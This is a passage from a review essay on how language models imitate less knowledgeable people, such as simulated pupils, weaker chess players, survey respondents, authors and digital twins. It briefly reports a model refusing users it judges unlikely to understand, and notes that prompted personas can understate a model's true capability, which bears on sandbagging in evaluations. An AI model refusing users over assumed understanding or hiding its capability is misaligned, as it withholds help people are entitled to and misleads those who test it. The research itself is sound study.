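Stereotypes in training text are the most convincing explanation for the dialect results. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which was trained without human feedback, with GPT-3.5, which was trained with it. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the models' open statements about African Americans rose from 0.22 to 1.05, but the favourability of the adjectives they associated with the dialect barely changed, from about −1.1 to −1.0. The two models differ in other ways too, but the prejudice was clearly present before raters could have introduced it. Hofmann and colleagues point to web pages that mock the dialect, and argue that developers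 filter out open racism more than this subtler kind. Genuine examples of the dialect are also scarce. Haq and Saldías report that *Data Caricatures* (2025) found African American English in at most 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets.

Raters' preferences could strengthen such a bias. Developers often use human ratings to train a reward model, which then scores the chatbot's answers during post-training. *Rejected Dialects* (Haq and Saldías, 2025) found that reward models often gave lower scores to texts in African American English. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that raters who know little about a subject may reward answers that confirm their misconceptions. This would explain the researchers' results only if the model also learned which users hold which misconceptions, and nobody has tested whether it does. The researchers also suggest that training a model not to misinform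 people could make it refuse to answer when a user seems unlikely to understand, which fits the wording of Claude's refusals.

A model might also simplify an answer because it has learned that some readers need simpler ones. This could explain part of the effect of asking health questions in less technical language. It can't explain why a model chooses a wrong answer on a multiple-choice test, where the correct option is no harder to read than the others. It also doesn't justify giving poorer students simpler explanations, since family income is a weak indicator of what a student already knows.

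### When a plainer answer helps

A plainer answer is better for a user who will read it themselves and would struggle with a technical one, as long as it contains the same facts, warnings and next steps. One of Xu and colleagues' questions was about the rule of observing an animal for ten days after a possible rabies exposure. A plain answer can avoid words like "prophylaxis" and still explain which animals the rule covers and what to do if the animal falls ill or disappears. The answer "watch the dog for ten days" is just as easy to read, but it leaves out information the user may urgently need.

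Xu and colleagues tried prompting models to keep the medical content constant and adapt only the language. Missing substance fell by about 8% for Claude and 6% for Qwen, hardly changed for GPT-5.4, and rose slightly for DeepSeek. These figures are averages over all the questions, so they don't show whether the gap between technical and less technical questions narrowed.

Emails and job applications are different because someone other than the user reads them. An applicant's use of "maybe" and "we" in a request is no reason to send the employer a simpler cover letter. A slightly lower reading grade level may do no harm, since plain writing can still be good. But the style should suit the employer and the job, and Van Koevering and Field recommend training models to write for a document's audience instead of following the tone of the request. They point out that the models already seem to do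 this with politeness.

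## Models playing weaker chess players and schoolchildren

In the cases so far, the less knowledgeable person was usually the user. A model can also play that role and answer as a beginner would. Trainee teachers practise on simulated pupils, and developers test tutoring systems on simulated learners. For both purposes, the simulation should make the mistakes a real learner would.

The model usually has far more knowledge than the learner it is simulating. When it gives a wrong answer, the relevant knowledge may be missing from its internal calculations during the simulation, or it may be present but have less influence on the answer. Often the model instead answers correctly where the learner would make a mistake. Researchers use the term "competence leakage" for knowledge or reasoning that appears in the model's answers but that the simulated person would not have.

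### A chess network that takes a rating as input

*Playing Dumb* studies Maia-2, a chess network trained to predict the move that a person with a given rating would play, including mistakes. Maia-2 is a transformer, the same general type of network as a language model. Unlike Karvonen's chess networks, it receives both players' ratings along with the position. The ratings come in 11 categories, from below 1100 to 2000 and above. The researchers gave both players the same rating and varied it while keeping the position and the network the same.

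The researchers looked for positions where Maia-2 predicts a poor move at low ratings, changes to the best move at some higher rating and never changes back. The move it predicts at the lowest rating also had to be a blunder, meaning it reduces the player's estimated chance of winning by more than ten percentage points. They found 1,147,280 such positions.

They then defined 172 concepts that a program can check from the pieces on the board. Most concern a single square, such as whether a piece on e5 has more attackers than defenders. Others cover tactics such as forks and pins. Linear probes could identify these concepts from the network's activations with about 96% accuracy on average, where guessing would give 50%, and the accuracy for a given concept hardly varied with the rating. Probes trained at the highest rating were still about 93% accurate when tested at the lowest. So when Maia-2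 predicts that a weak player will leave a piece to be captured, its activations generally still contain the information that the piece is under attack.

The researchers also tried to recover the better moves. The network's output layer contains 8.2% of its parameters and turns its final activations into a preference for each possible move. For each of 71 concepts with enough suitable positions, the researchers retrained a copy of this layer to choose the best move at every rating, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. In a separate test, they used a sparse autoencoder to find features associated with each concept and amplified them. The table shows how often Maia-2 chose the best move after each intervention.

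| Rating | No change | Random features amplified | Concept's features amplified | Output layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

The researchers chose positions that Maia-2 gets wrong at the lowest rating, so its accuracy in that category is zero by design, and the 14.4% figure doesn't describe ordinary games between weak players. The improvement is still large. An output layer retrained only on activations from the highest rating reached 80.0% in the lowest band, so most of the improvement didn't depend on training with low-rating activations. Amplifying the features changed the probes' accuracy by less than one percentage point.

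### What the weaker player lacks

*Playing Dumb* concludes that a low rating mainly changes how Maia-2 uses its knowledge of these concepts, and the results support this. However, the probes' steady accuracy may depend a lot on the network's design. Maia-2 extracts features of the board before the rating has any effect. Two later blocks process those features differently depending on the rating, but each block adds its results to the existing features. Much of the original description of the board should therefore survive at any rating, and the probes' accuracy could come from that. Running the same probes on an untrained network, as Karvonen did, would show how much of the 96% requires any knowledge of chess.

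The recovery tests also gave the network some help. To correct a mistake involving a piece on e5, the researchers used an output layer trained only on positions where the best move dealt with that same threat. Such a layer could do well partly by learning to favour captures on e5. On positions involving other concepts, these layers did worse on average than the original one at every rating band from 1200 up. The researchers see this as a sign that each layer draws on knowledge of its own concept. But matching the layer to the threat also, in effect, gave the network information about which threat mattered, as did amplifying the features. A real beginner may see several threats and not know which one is urgent. Whether that is a lack of knowledge or a failure to use it is partly a matter of definition.

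The researchers are cautious about where in the network the adjustment normally happens. The rating enters the two blocks before the output layer, which is the same at every rating. Retraining the output layer shows what can be recovered from the activations, but not how Maia-2 produces weak moves. They also don't claim to have found the only mechanism. Their concepts describe the current position, so the study doesn't test whether the network looks fewer moves ahead when it predicts a weak player's move.

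### Fifth-graders who get almost everything right

Maia-2 learned from the mistakes of real players at each level, but a language model usually gets only a description of the person it should imitate. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) tested how well such descriptions work, using reading tests taken by 2,359 Norwegian pupils aged 8 to 11. The pupils gave 71,789 answers to 750 questions about 156 short texts. Balog and Bakken divided the pupils into two groups by class. One group of 1,198 pupils, which served as the standard for the models, answered 68.7% of the questions correctly, and the other group answered 66.1% correctly.

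Six models were told to answer as a typical 10- or 11-year-old in Norway, and that the student might not always be right. The models answered 95.6% to 98.5% of the questions correctly. The two strongest, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.7-Flash, scored highest and were therefore the least realistic. Writing the instructions in Norwegian hardly changed the scores of the two models tested that way.

Balog and Bakken also found much less variety among the simulated pupils than among the real ones. Their method partly explains this, because giving all 1,198 simulated pupils the same description of a typical child was like testing one child 1,198 times. The shared description doesn't explain the score of 97%, which no typical child in this group would have reached.

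Balog and Bakken told two models to play a below-average reader who gets 65% to 70% of the questions right. Llama-3.3-70B was still 28 percentage points away from the pupils' average, while Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite came within 7 points.

### Limiting what the model can remember

Balog and Bakken's own solution is to remove most of the text. In one version of their simulator, the model reads the text and writes down four facts that seem important. The program then removes the text, and the model answers the questions using only those facts. They chose four because research on working memory suggests that adults can hold about four items at a time and children perhaps fewer. In another version, the model sees each question first and picks out two facts that seem relevant to it, like a pupil scanning the page for an answer.

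| Model | Score with persona prompt | Distance from pupils' average | Distance with four facts per text | Distance with two facts per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x22B | 95.6% | 26.9 points | 12.4 | 23.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.8% | 27.1 | 9.6 | 22.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.6% | 27.9 | 3.7 | 23.8 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 97.2% | 28.5 | 3.1 | 23.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.4% | 28.7 | 12.9 | 27.1 |
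| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 98.5% | 29.8 | 9.1 | 28.1 |

Limiting the model to four facts per text closed 54% to 89% of the gap and brought the spread of scores much closer to that of real pupils. Letting the model choose two facts for each question left most of the gap, presumably because a capable model is good at finding the two facts it needs.

A simulator can match the number of mistakes pupils make more easily than it can match which questions they get wrong. Question difficulty correlated at 0.895 between the two groups of pupils, but only at 0.224 to 0.377 between the four-fact simulator and the pupils, depending on the model. The two-fact version did somewhat better, at 0.285 to 0.455. Random guessing reached 0.409, probably because guessing works better on true-or-false questions than on questions with several boxes to tick, which the pupils also found hardest.

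The four-fact simulator fails when the answer isn't among its four facts. A child might instead have misunderstood the right sentence, or remembered an amusing detail and missed the main point. When Balog and Bakken had the model choose twelve important facts and then kept four of them at random, the results were about as good, so the number of facts seems to matter more than which facts they are. They acknowledge that the model still selects and paraphrases facts better than a child would, and claim only that limiting its information makes the scores more realistic.

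The simulator and the simple prompt to act as a below-average reader also perform more similarly than the paper suggests. On Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, the prompt ranked the questions by difficulty slightly better than either version of the simulator, but its overall score was less realistic than the four-fact version's.

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*. A simulated student with a particular misconception should apply it wherever it is relevant, make the same mistake on equivalent questions and throughout a conversation, and otherwise perform at its assigned level. They describe a "competence paradox" in asking this of a model trained to be broadly capable, because it cannot "unknow" what an expert knows. Its mistakes may therefore be small departures from expert reasoning rather than the result of a stable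 misconception. They recommend that developers state exactly what a simulated student knows, where its errors come from and whether it can learn.

### Keeping up a misconception in conversation

*Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) studied simulated pupils whose developers had written such descriptions. Teachers had practised with them on first-grade addition, third-grade subtraction and a fifth-grade science problem. In an invented example, a pupil who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger would say that 52 − 38 is 26. It would be competence leakage if the simulated pupil borrowed a ten and answered 14, or if it noticed and corrected its mistake when it was supposed to keep the misconception.

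Xu and colleagues examined 130 conversations in which human reviewers had found at least one departure from the pupil's description. Knowledge or methods that the pupil should not have had accounted for 66.9% of the departures in subtraction, 55.4% in science and 36.5% in addition. Inappropriate self-awareness or learning accounted for another 8% to 12%, so fewer than half of the departures in addition made the pupil too competent. These figures don't show how often simulated pupils go wrong, because every conversation was chosen for containing a departure.

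The researchers then took cases of leakage and put the teacher's last question to five GPT models again, with or without the earlier conversation. GPT-5.3-chat, which had produced the original leaks, departed from the pupil's description in 61.7% of the subtraction trials without the earlier conversation. The rate rose to 88.3% when the researchers replayed the conversation turn by turn, and was 70.0% when the model generated its own side of the conversation anew. The corresponding rates in science were 21.6%, 37.3% and 33.3%.

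Xu and colleagues suggest that a conversation puts pressure on the model to respond helpfully to the teacher as well as to keep the misconception. That is plausible, but their choice of cases could also produce the pattern. GPT-5.3-chat had failed at that same point in the conversation in every case, so restoring the conversation recreates the conditions of a known failure. A fair comparison would also include questions that the simulated pupil had handled well.

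More capable models generally leaked less in this test, the opposite of the trend in the reading tests. This may be because a strong model can follow a detailed description of a misconception but has to guess what "a typical 10-year-old" would get wrong. Having GPT-5.5 reason at length before answering did not consistently reduce leakage, and slightly increased it when the earlier conversation was included.

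Sounding like a novice takes more than giving wrong answers. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026) used 630 remarks that ten university students made while working through chemistry problems. They asked GPT-4.1 to act as a novice and produce the student's next remark, then compared it with what the student actually said. The model's remarks were much longer and followed more closely from what came before. In one case the student said only "Two atoms", while the model wrote that it would go "step by step" and then laid out a solution to most of the problem. Giving the model more information about the problem made its remarks even more orderly.

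GPT-4.1 also expected too much of the students. They got about 36% of the steps right, but the model put their chance of success at 69% on average, or 83% when it had more context. This may be partly because the model has trouble stating probabilities. When it had to answer yes or no with the shorter context, it predicted success in only 42% of cases, but those answers were hardly related to which steps the students got right. Borchers and colleagues deliberately kept the prompt short and didn't describe how novices talk, so a fuller prompt might produce more realistic remarks. They doubt that instructions alone would be enough, and suggest training models on recordings of real students.

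### When models do hold back

An earlier study, *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2024), reached a more favourable conclusion. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played children aged one to six in 1,296 conversations with a parent. One of the two tasks uses a story in which Maxi puts chocolate in a cupboard and his mother moves it to a drawer while he is out playing. The parent asks the child where Maxi will look for it. Three-year-olds often say the drawer, because that is where the chocolate is, but most children correctly say the cupboard by about four and a half.

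Both models generally gave more correct answers as the simulated child's age rose, and their language became more complex. GPT-4 produced the repeated syllables of a one-year-old ("Cup-cup! Choco!"). These results are evidence that a model can lower its performance to suit a persona. But GPT-4 was often right about Maxi even when playing a one-year-old. In another conversation, one of the models answered correctly as a two-year-old ("Cupboard!"), then added a note that children of that age may not yet understand that other people have different beliefs.

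Some of the prompts never mentioned an age and began instead with about a hundred lines of real conversation between a parent and a child. The simulated child's answers still tended to improve with the age of the child in the transcript. The models seem to have picked up something about the child's level from the way the child spoke. Copying could explain short, simple replies after a two-year-old's transcript, but it doesn't easily explain a wrong answer about Maxi, who doesn't appear in the transcript.

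The success of these simulations probably depends on how well known the task is, because a model may imitate ignorance much better when its training data includes the typical wrong answer. Psychologists have written for decades about the wrong answer children give on such tasks and the age at which they stop giving it, and Milička and colleagues think it likely that the tasks were in the models' training data. By contrast, little in a model's training would indicate which of 750 Norwegian reading questions a fifth-grader will miss.

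Recent models can also keep a character from revealing a specific fact the character shouldn't know. In one scene from *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026), a character who speaks no Spanish overhears two mechanics discussing in Spanish where someone has hidden a mirror. A companion then asks the character what the mechanics were talking about. The model can read the Spanish, but the character shouldn't be able to answer. Each scene has a twin with a different object and place. Zhang subtracted the rate at which characters mentioned the fact from the twin scene from the rate at which they mentioned the fact from their own scene, which removes the effect of lucky guesses.

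Across eleven open-weight models, the difference was 67 percentage points for speech in a language the character didn't know and 72 points for speech the character couldn't hear. Most of the models answered correctly when Zhang asked what the character could perceive, so they had usually understood the scene. Among the proprietary models, GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 stayed at or below one point in the main tests, and still used nearly all the information the character was allowed to have. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 26 points for unknown languages, but only 3 when it reasoned for longer. Longer reasoning had little effect on most of the open-weight models.

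Some of the good results depended on how the prompt was written. Gemma-4-31B went from 0 to 62 points when Zhang changed only the layout of the information about the scene. Changing several features of the prompt together raised Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0 to 21 points. Only removing the forbidden information, leaving just what the character could observe, worked for every open-weight model. Balog and Bakken's simulator relies on the same idea, but their task is harder because nobody has a list of everything that a 10-year-old doesn't know, whereas Zhang's program can identify exactly which sentence to remove.

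### Denying knowledge and still using it

A model playing a character may deny knowing something and still be influenced by it. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, tested this with simulated survey respondents, which companies use to try out products and questionnaires. They paired obscure real items with similar-looking invented ones, such as "psyllium husk" and "psyllyer humb". The prompt said the respondent had never heard of the item. When asked, neither of the two models tested claimed to know a real item in any of its 96 questions.

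Across five models from the GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 families, respondents still rated real items with a good record 0.32 points higher than the invented ones on a seven-point scale. For real items with a bad record, the average difference was close to zero, but respondents rated household chemicals 0.57 points below their invented twins and brands 0.63 points above theirs.

Lee and colleagues separate two possible influences. A real name may seem familiar, which would raise the rating whatever the item's record. The model may also use what it knows about the item, which would raise the rating of good items and lower that of bad ones. If the second influence is equally strong in both directions, then

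$$\text{familiarity} = \frac{d_{\text{good}} + d_{\text{bad}}}{2}, \qquad \text{content} = \frac{d_{\text{good}} - d_{\text{bad}}}{2}$$

where each $d$ is the average rating of the real items minus that of their twins. For household chemicals, $d_{\text{good}}$ is 0.285 and $d_{\text{bad}}$ is −0.565, which gives −0.14 for familiarity and 0.43 for content. For brands, the values are 0.505 and 0.631, which give 0.57 for familiarity and −0.06 for content. Lee and colleagues point out that the chemicals question asked fairly directly about hazards, while the brands question asked about willingness to buy, so the wording of the question may decide which influence is stronger.

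A person who had never heard of psyllium husk might also prefer it to "psyllyer humb", if only because "husk" is a word. Without ratings from such people, the study can't show how much of the difference is leakage. It does show that asking a simulated respondent what it knows is a poor way to check whether its other answers stay within the limits of that knowledge.

### What carries over from chess to language

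Maia-2 and the language models fail in opposite ways. Maia-2 makes a beginner's mistakes although its activations contain information that could support better moves. A language model playing a beginner often lets its knowledge through. The difference in training is one likely reason. Maia-2's only goal was to predict what people of each rating would do, and real games showed it their mistakes. Post-training rewards a chat model for accurate and helpful answers, and a prompt asking for a fifth-grader has to work against that. (Base models, which have not had this training, may be better suited to simulating people.)

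A language model that performs poorly may still have the knowledge to do better. Its parameters stay the same when it plays a child, so it will usually answer the same question correctly without the persona. *Playing Dumb* notes that this matters for testing a model's capabilities, since a result from one prompt can understate what the model would do with another.

The chess result doesn't settle whether a language model's activations also contain the right answer while it gives a wrong one in character. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a probe trained to separate true from false answers gave reversed readings during role-play. The researchers replayed a conversation in which the model, Gemma 3, appeared to make mystical claims about chakras and finally described itself as a god. Afterwards, the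 probe scored false answers about chakras as more factual than true ones, while its readings for basic science stayed roughly the same. In a scripted argument between two models about whether they were conscious, the readings switched back and forth as the speaker changed.

This seems to differ from Maia-2, whose probes gave almost the same readings at every rating, but the probes measured different things. The Maia-2 probes tested for facts about the board, such as whether a piece is under attack. A closer match for Lampinen and colleagues' probe would detect which move Maia-2 treats as best, and its readings might well change with the rating. Lampinen and colleagues think the reversal occurs because their model's activations reflect the role it is playing, not because the model has lost knowledge. Their probe's readings changed much less after the model had written a story on a similar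 theme, which fits that view.

To repeat the chess study with a language model, researchers would need tasks on which the persona reliably lowers the model's performance, and an independent way to label the relevant knowledge. Reading tests might provide the labels, because each question has a known answer in the text, but it is hard to get enough mistakes to study. Llama-3.3-70B, whose activations researchers can examine, answered nearly 97% of the questions correctly when playing a fifth-grader, and telling it to play a below-average reader made almost no difference.

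## Continuing a real person's side of a conversation

A simulated pupil is usually an invented character, so nobody can check its answers against a real pupil's. Kang and colleagues avoided this problem when they tested their claim that base models simulate people better than assistants do. They had models take over from real people partway through a conversation, as Blevins and colleagues had done.

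### Base models and assistants take the next turn

The conversations were in English and came from five collections. One was from Reddit, and two contained conversations with chatbots (WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M). In the last two, people planned a trip (DialOp) or looked for restaurants and attractions (MultiWOZ). At each of 4,185 points in these conversations, every model wrote eight alternatives to the turn a real person had written next.

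Kang and colleagues paired each base model with its assistant version, so any difference between the two should come from post-training. The base model received only the conversation so far, ending with a label for the person whose turn it was. The assistant also received an instruction to continue as that person.

One test measured perplexity, or how poorly each model predicted a piece of text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing between ten equally likely ones. A model that had learned exactly how people continue these conversations should have about the same perplexity on human replies as on its own.

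Another test, MAUVE, compares the whole collection of human replies with the model's. It converts each reply into a list of numbers reflecting its meaning, groups similar replies, and compares how the two collections are distributed across the groups. A score near 1 means the distributions are almost the same. The score falls if the model never writes some kinds of reply that people write, or often writes kinds that people rarely do.

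The table shows results for Reddit. The last column is the Vendi score, which estimates the number of distinct replies among the eight.

| Model | Perplexity of human replies | Perplexity of its own replies | MAUVE | Different replies out of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B, base | 10.7 | 17.2 | .97 | 6.2 |
| Mistral-Small-24B, assistant | 13.4 | 10.4 | .90 | 5.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, base | 12.9 | 16.5 | .97 | 6.4 |
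| Qwen2.5-14B, assistant | 32.2 | 2.8 | .77 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, base | 13.3 | 21.2 | .96 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3-14B, assistant | 86.0 | 3.3 | .78 | 3.3 |

Kang and colleagues give full results for six pairs on all five collections. In all 30 comparisons, the base model assigned higher probability to human replies than the assistant did, and it had the higher MAUVE score in 28. The figure of 86 for Qwen3-14B may partly reflect the format, because that model normally writes out its reasoning before it replies, and the human replies included no written reasoning.

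Kang and colleagues say that base models have almost the same perplexity on human text as on their own. This overstates the similarity, since on WildChat the Mistral base model's perplexity was 9.0 for its own replies and 3.6 for human ones. Two of the six assistants also had higher perplexity on their own WildChat replies than on human ones. Perhaps some users paste in long, predictable passages. The differences within pairs are better evidence than the claim of near equality.

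Base models also gave more varied replies in all 30 comparisons, but random text would also score very well on variety. The study had only one human reply at each point, so it can't show how much variety real people would have produced.

### What the simulated speakers do with their turns

Two replies can use similar words but serve different functions in a conversation. For MultiWOZ, a program labelled each turn by its function, such as giving information, making a request or saying thanks. Kang and colleagues then compared how often these acts, and sequences of them, occurred in human and simulated turns, where a distance of 0 means identical frequencies. For sequences of three acts, the base model was closer to people in four of the six pairs, sometimes by very little (.330 against .346 for Mistral). For single acts, it was closer in only three. These results weakly support their claim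 that base models better reproduce how people act in conversation.

The difference was clearer in the trip-planning conversations, where each person had a private list of preferences, such as outdoor seating. When the other speaker opened one conversation by asking how they were, the person just said they were fine. The base model replied similarly, while the assistant immediately asked for places that were "COVID friendly" and had outdoor seating. Assistants expressed an average of 2.8 to 6.6 preferences per turn, compared with 0.9 for people and 0.9 to 1.2 for base models. Kang and colleagues note that the assistants' preferences were easier for the labelling model to detect, because assistants tended to repeat the wording of the list while base models paraphrased it.

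### Letting an assistant choose among drafts

Base models sometimes write replies that don't fit the conversation, and they can lose track of what the speaker wanted. Kang and colleagues therefore tried a tandem method, in which a base model writes several drafts and an assistant chooses one. The assistant must return the draft exactly as written, so it can't introduce its own style.

They conclude that tandem models achieve the best overall accuracy and diversity, but the full results only partly support this. The tandem method came closest to people on conversational acts, with a distance of .280 for sequences of three. On Reddit, however, choosing among the Mistral base model's drafts lowered the number of different replies from 6.2 to 5.4 and MAUVE from .97 to .93. On MultiWOZ, the method raised MAUVE from .67 to .87 with Mistral's drafts but lowered it from .71 to .40 with drafts from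 Qwen3-14B's base model.

The drafts matter more than how the model chooses among them. When the Qwen3-14B assistant chose from its own drafts for Reddit, variety stayed low, at 3.1 different replies out of eight.

### Why a sample of dialogue narrows down the speaker

Many developers create a simulated user by giving a model a list of traits. Suppose the list describes a married 45-year-old nurse from Ohio. The nurse might mention two sons in one run and have no children in the next. Kang and colleagues argue that the model has sampled two different people who both fit the description, so the difference isn't an error. In the mixture formula, the list leaves the probability spread over many speakers.

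A few messages written by a particular nurse would rule out far more possible speakers than the description "a nurse" would, since every joke or complaint is a further clue. Long first-person life stories can also narrow down the speaker. If the text doesn't reveal the simulated speaker's age or politics, researchers can still find out by asking. Kang and colleagues advise adding the answer to the context if later replies need to agree with it, since the model has no other lasting record of it.

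This argument is plausible, but the experiments don't test it directly. Every model received dialogue, and none received only a list of traits. Some of the dialogue also reveals very little. For example, one exchange is a greeting followed by a question about which version of ChatGPT is answering.

The experiments also don't separate inferring a speaker from copying one. In a Reddit example, a player writes "i dont use flares", and the Mistral base model continues as that player with "im just disappointed that im not better". The word "im" appears nowhere earlier in the thread, so the model has extended the habit of leaving out apostrophes to a new word rather than copying one, but it could still be matching surface style. A useful control would replace the player's earlier messages with someone else's on the same subject and measure how much worse the predictions get.

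### Imitating an author's style

MAUVE compares a model's whole collection of replies with a collection of human ones, so shuffling the model's replies between conversations would not change its score. Authorship tests are stricter because they require a text to resemble one particular person's writing.

In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) had six models imitate 100 Amazon product reviewers. Each model received three of a person's reviews, about 2,100 words in all, and wrote a new one about a different type of product. A neural network trained to recognise authorship then measured the distance between the new review and the originals. Gupta and Ishihara counted an imitation as successful if this distance was below the threshold that best separated pairs of texts by the same author from pairs by different authors. They had chosen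 reviewers whose own reviews all passed this test, so these people's styles should be easier to imitate than most.

Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 32.5% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 2.5% and Grok 4.1 Fast 1.5%. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never succeeded. All six models were available in January 2026, and newer ones may do better.

Gemini succeeded largely by copying. With a simple prompt, its reviews contained 743 exact matches with sentences in the samples, and with a prompt that forbade copying, they still contained 690. By comparison, two halves of the reviewers' own work shared 58 sentences. Grok's few successes disappeared with the prompt that forbade copying, but that prompt also differed in other ways.

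Most of the other models reused an author's phrases less than the author did, though a good imitation should repeat some of a person's favourite expressions. The models also kept habits of their own, and a classifier could tell whether a review was written by a person or by a particular one of the six models with about 87% accuracy. Reviewers whose reviews closely resembled one another were easier for five of the six models to imitate. An unusual style made no reliable difference.

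Other tests of simple prompts reached similar results. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) found that models struggled to imitate informal writing from forums and blogs but did better with news articles and emails. In *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026), GPT-4o's imitations failed to evade established authorship tests. Gupta and Ishihara, however, cite a 2025 study by Alperin and colleagues in which attacks designed to defeat such tests succeeded up to 78% of the time.

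Further training can make a larger difference than prompting. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and writers from leading American creative writing programmes imitate 50 award-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. Readers saw a human and an AI imitation without knowing which was which, and chose the one closer to the author's style. The 28 expert readers chose prompted AI about 29% of the time (calculated from the reported odds ratio), while 516 general readers were evenly divided.

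Chakrabarty and colleagues then trained a separate version of ChatGPT on the complete works of each of 30 authors from the study. Expert readers now preferred the AI's style 74% of the time, and general readers 80%. A commercial AI detector that had flagged 97% of the prompted passages flagged 3% of the passages from the trained versions. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) also reports that expert readers' preferences reversed after such training.

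These readers compared AI with human imitators, not with unpublished passages by the authors. The results show that a trained model can seem closer to an author than a skilled imitator does, but not that it can pass for the author. A novelist's complete works also provide far more text than the three reviews in Gupta and Ishihara's test, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

### Digital twins

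Simulating a person also means predicting what they would think or choose. A digital twin is a model given detailed information about a real person so that it can answer as they would. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their lives and opinions. They put each full transcript into a model's prompt and had the model answer questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes.

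The twins chose the person's own answer 69% of the time. People repeated only 81% of their own answers two weeks later, so the twins were 85% as accurate as people were at reproducing their own answers. Twins given only age, gender, race and political ideology scored 71% on this relative measure. Twins given the interviews as bullet points, without the original phrasing, still scored 83%. The twins were therefore relying mainly on what people had said about themselves and not on how they spoke.

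A high score of this kind can still reflect little that is specific to the person. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues ran 19 new studies with people from *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of over 2,000 people's answers to more than 500 questions. They compared digital twins given all of a person's earlier answers with simpler versions.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation with the person |
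|---|---|---|
| None (random answers, no model) | .629 | .001 |
| None | .734 | .080 |
| Demographics only | .746 | .145 |
| All earlier answers | .748 | .197 |

The correlations compare different people's answers to the same question, so they measure how well the twins predict which people will give higher answers than others. Park and colleagues' 2024 study correlated answers across questions instead. If nearly everyone likes holidays more than dental work, a twin that gives the average answer to each question will do well on that measure without using any information about the individual.

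Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, separate these influences by dividing each answer into three parts:

$$\text{answer} = \text{average answer to the question} + \text{stable difference} + \text{noise}$$

Suppose people rate a policy 60 out of 100 on average, and one person rates it 80, then 74 a month later. That person is consistently above average, and the change between the two ratings is noise. Ahn and colleagues used data from people who had answered the same questions twice to estimate that 61% of the variation around the average was stable. Most of this stable variation was specific to particular questions rather than due to a general tendency to give high or low answers.

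The language model recovered about a tenth of this question-specific part, while a person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58%. In all four datasets that Ahn and colleagues analysed, predicting the average of other people's answers for everyone was more accurate than using the model. This baseline has the advantage of using other people's answers to the same question, which a researcher with a new question won't have.

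Further training, which worked well for literary style, did not help these twins match individuals. Training GPT-4.1 on people's earlier answers raised the spread of its predictions from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but the predictions captured less of what was distinctive about each person's answers.

A November 2026 revision of the interview study reports more favourable results. Park and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 and compared each twin's answers with the person's and with those of a generic simulation that had no information about anyone. Twins given only demographics matched the generic simulation 75% of the time and the person 61%. Twins given both interviews and survey answers clearly used information about the individual, matching the person 73% of the time and the generic simulation 64%. People matched their own earlier answers 80% of the time.

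The type of question may explain much of the difference between the studies. The interviews contained the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave some basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. But in economic games about sharing money, even the richest simulations were no more accurate than predicting the average choice. Ahn and colleagues also found that twins captured individual differences much better on questions about support for policies than on other questions, although people's differences were about equally stable on both kinds of question. A long record seems to help when it bears on the question, and much less when the model has to guess an unrelated choice from the person's general character.

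### Losing the persona over a conversation

Survey questions and single replies don't test whether a model can stay in character for long. Persona drift is a model's movement away from its assigned or default persona during a conversation. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) studied it in simulated students with moderate or severe ADHD, whose symptoms include being easily distracted. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models each played a student telling a friend about the school day.

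Leins and colleagues ran 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each. After every four turns, the same four models, acting as judges, rated the student on 18 symptoms, giving a total score between 0 and 54. The researchers tried three kinds of message to keep the student in character: a two-sentence reminder to follow the persona, the full persona description again, and a new instruction about the behaviours that had changed. They sent the first two either on a fixed schedule or only when the score had moved too far from its starting point.

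| Message to the simulated student | First score | Last score | Reduction in the rate of later decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Short reminder, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder, after drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona, after drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific instruction, after drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

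The percentages cover only the decline after the second rating, when the messages could begin to have an effect. The fitted trends imply that, without any message, the score had already fallen by about eight points before then, so the last score is well below the first even with specific instructions.

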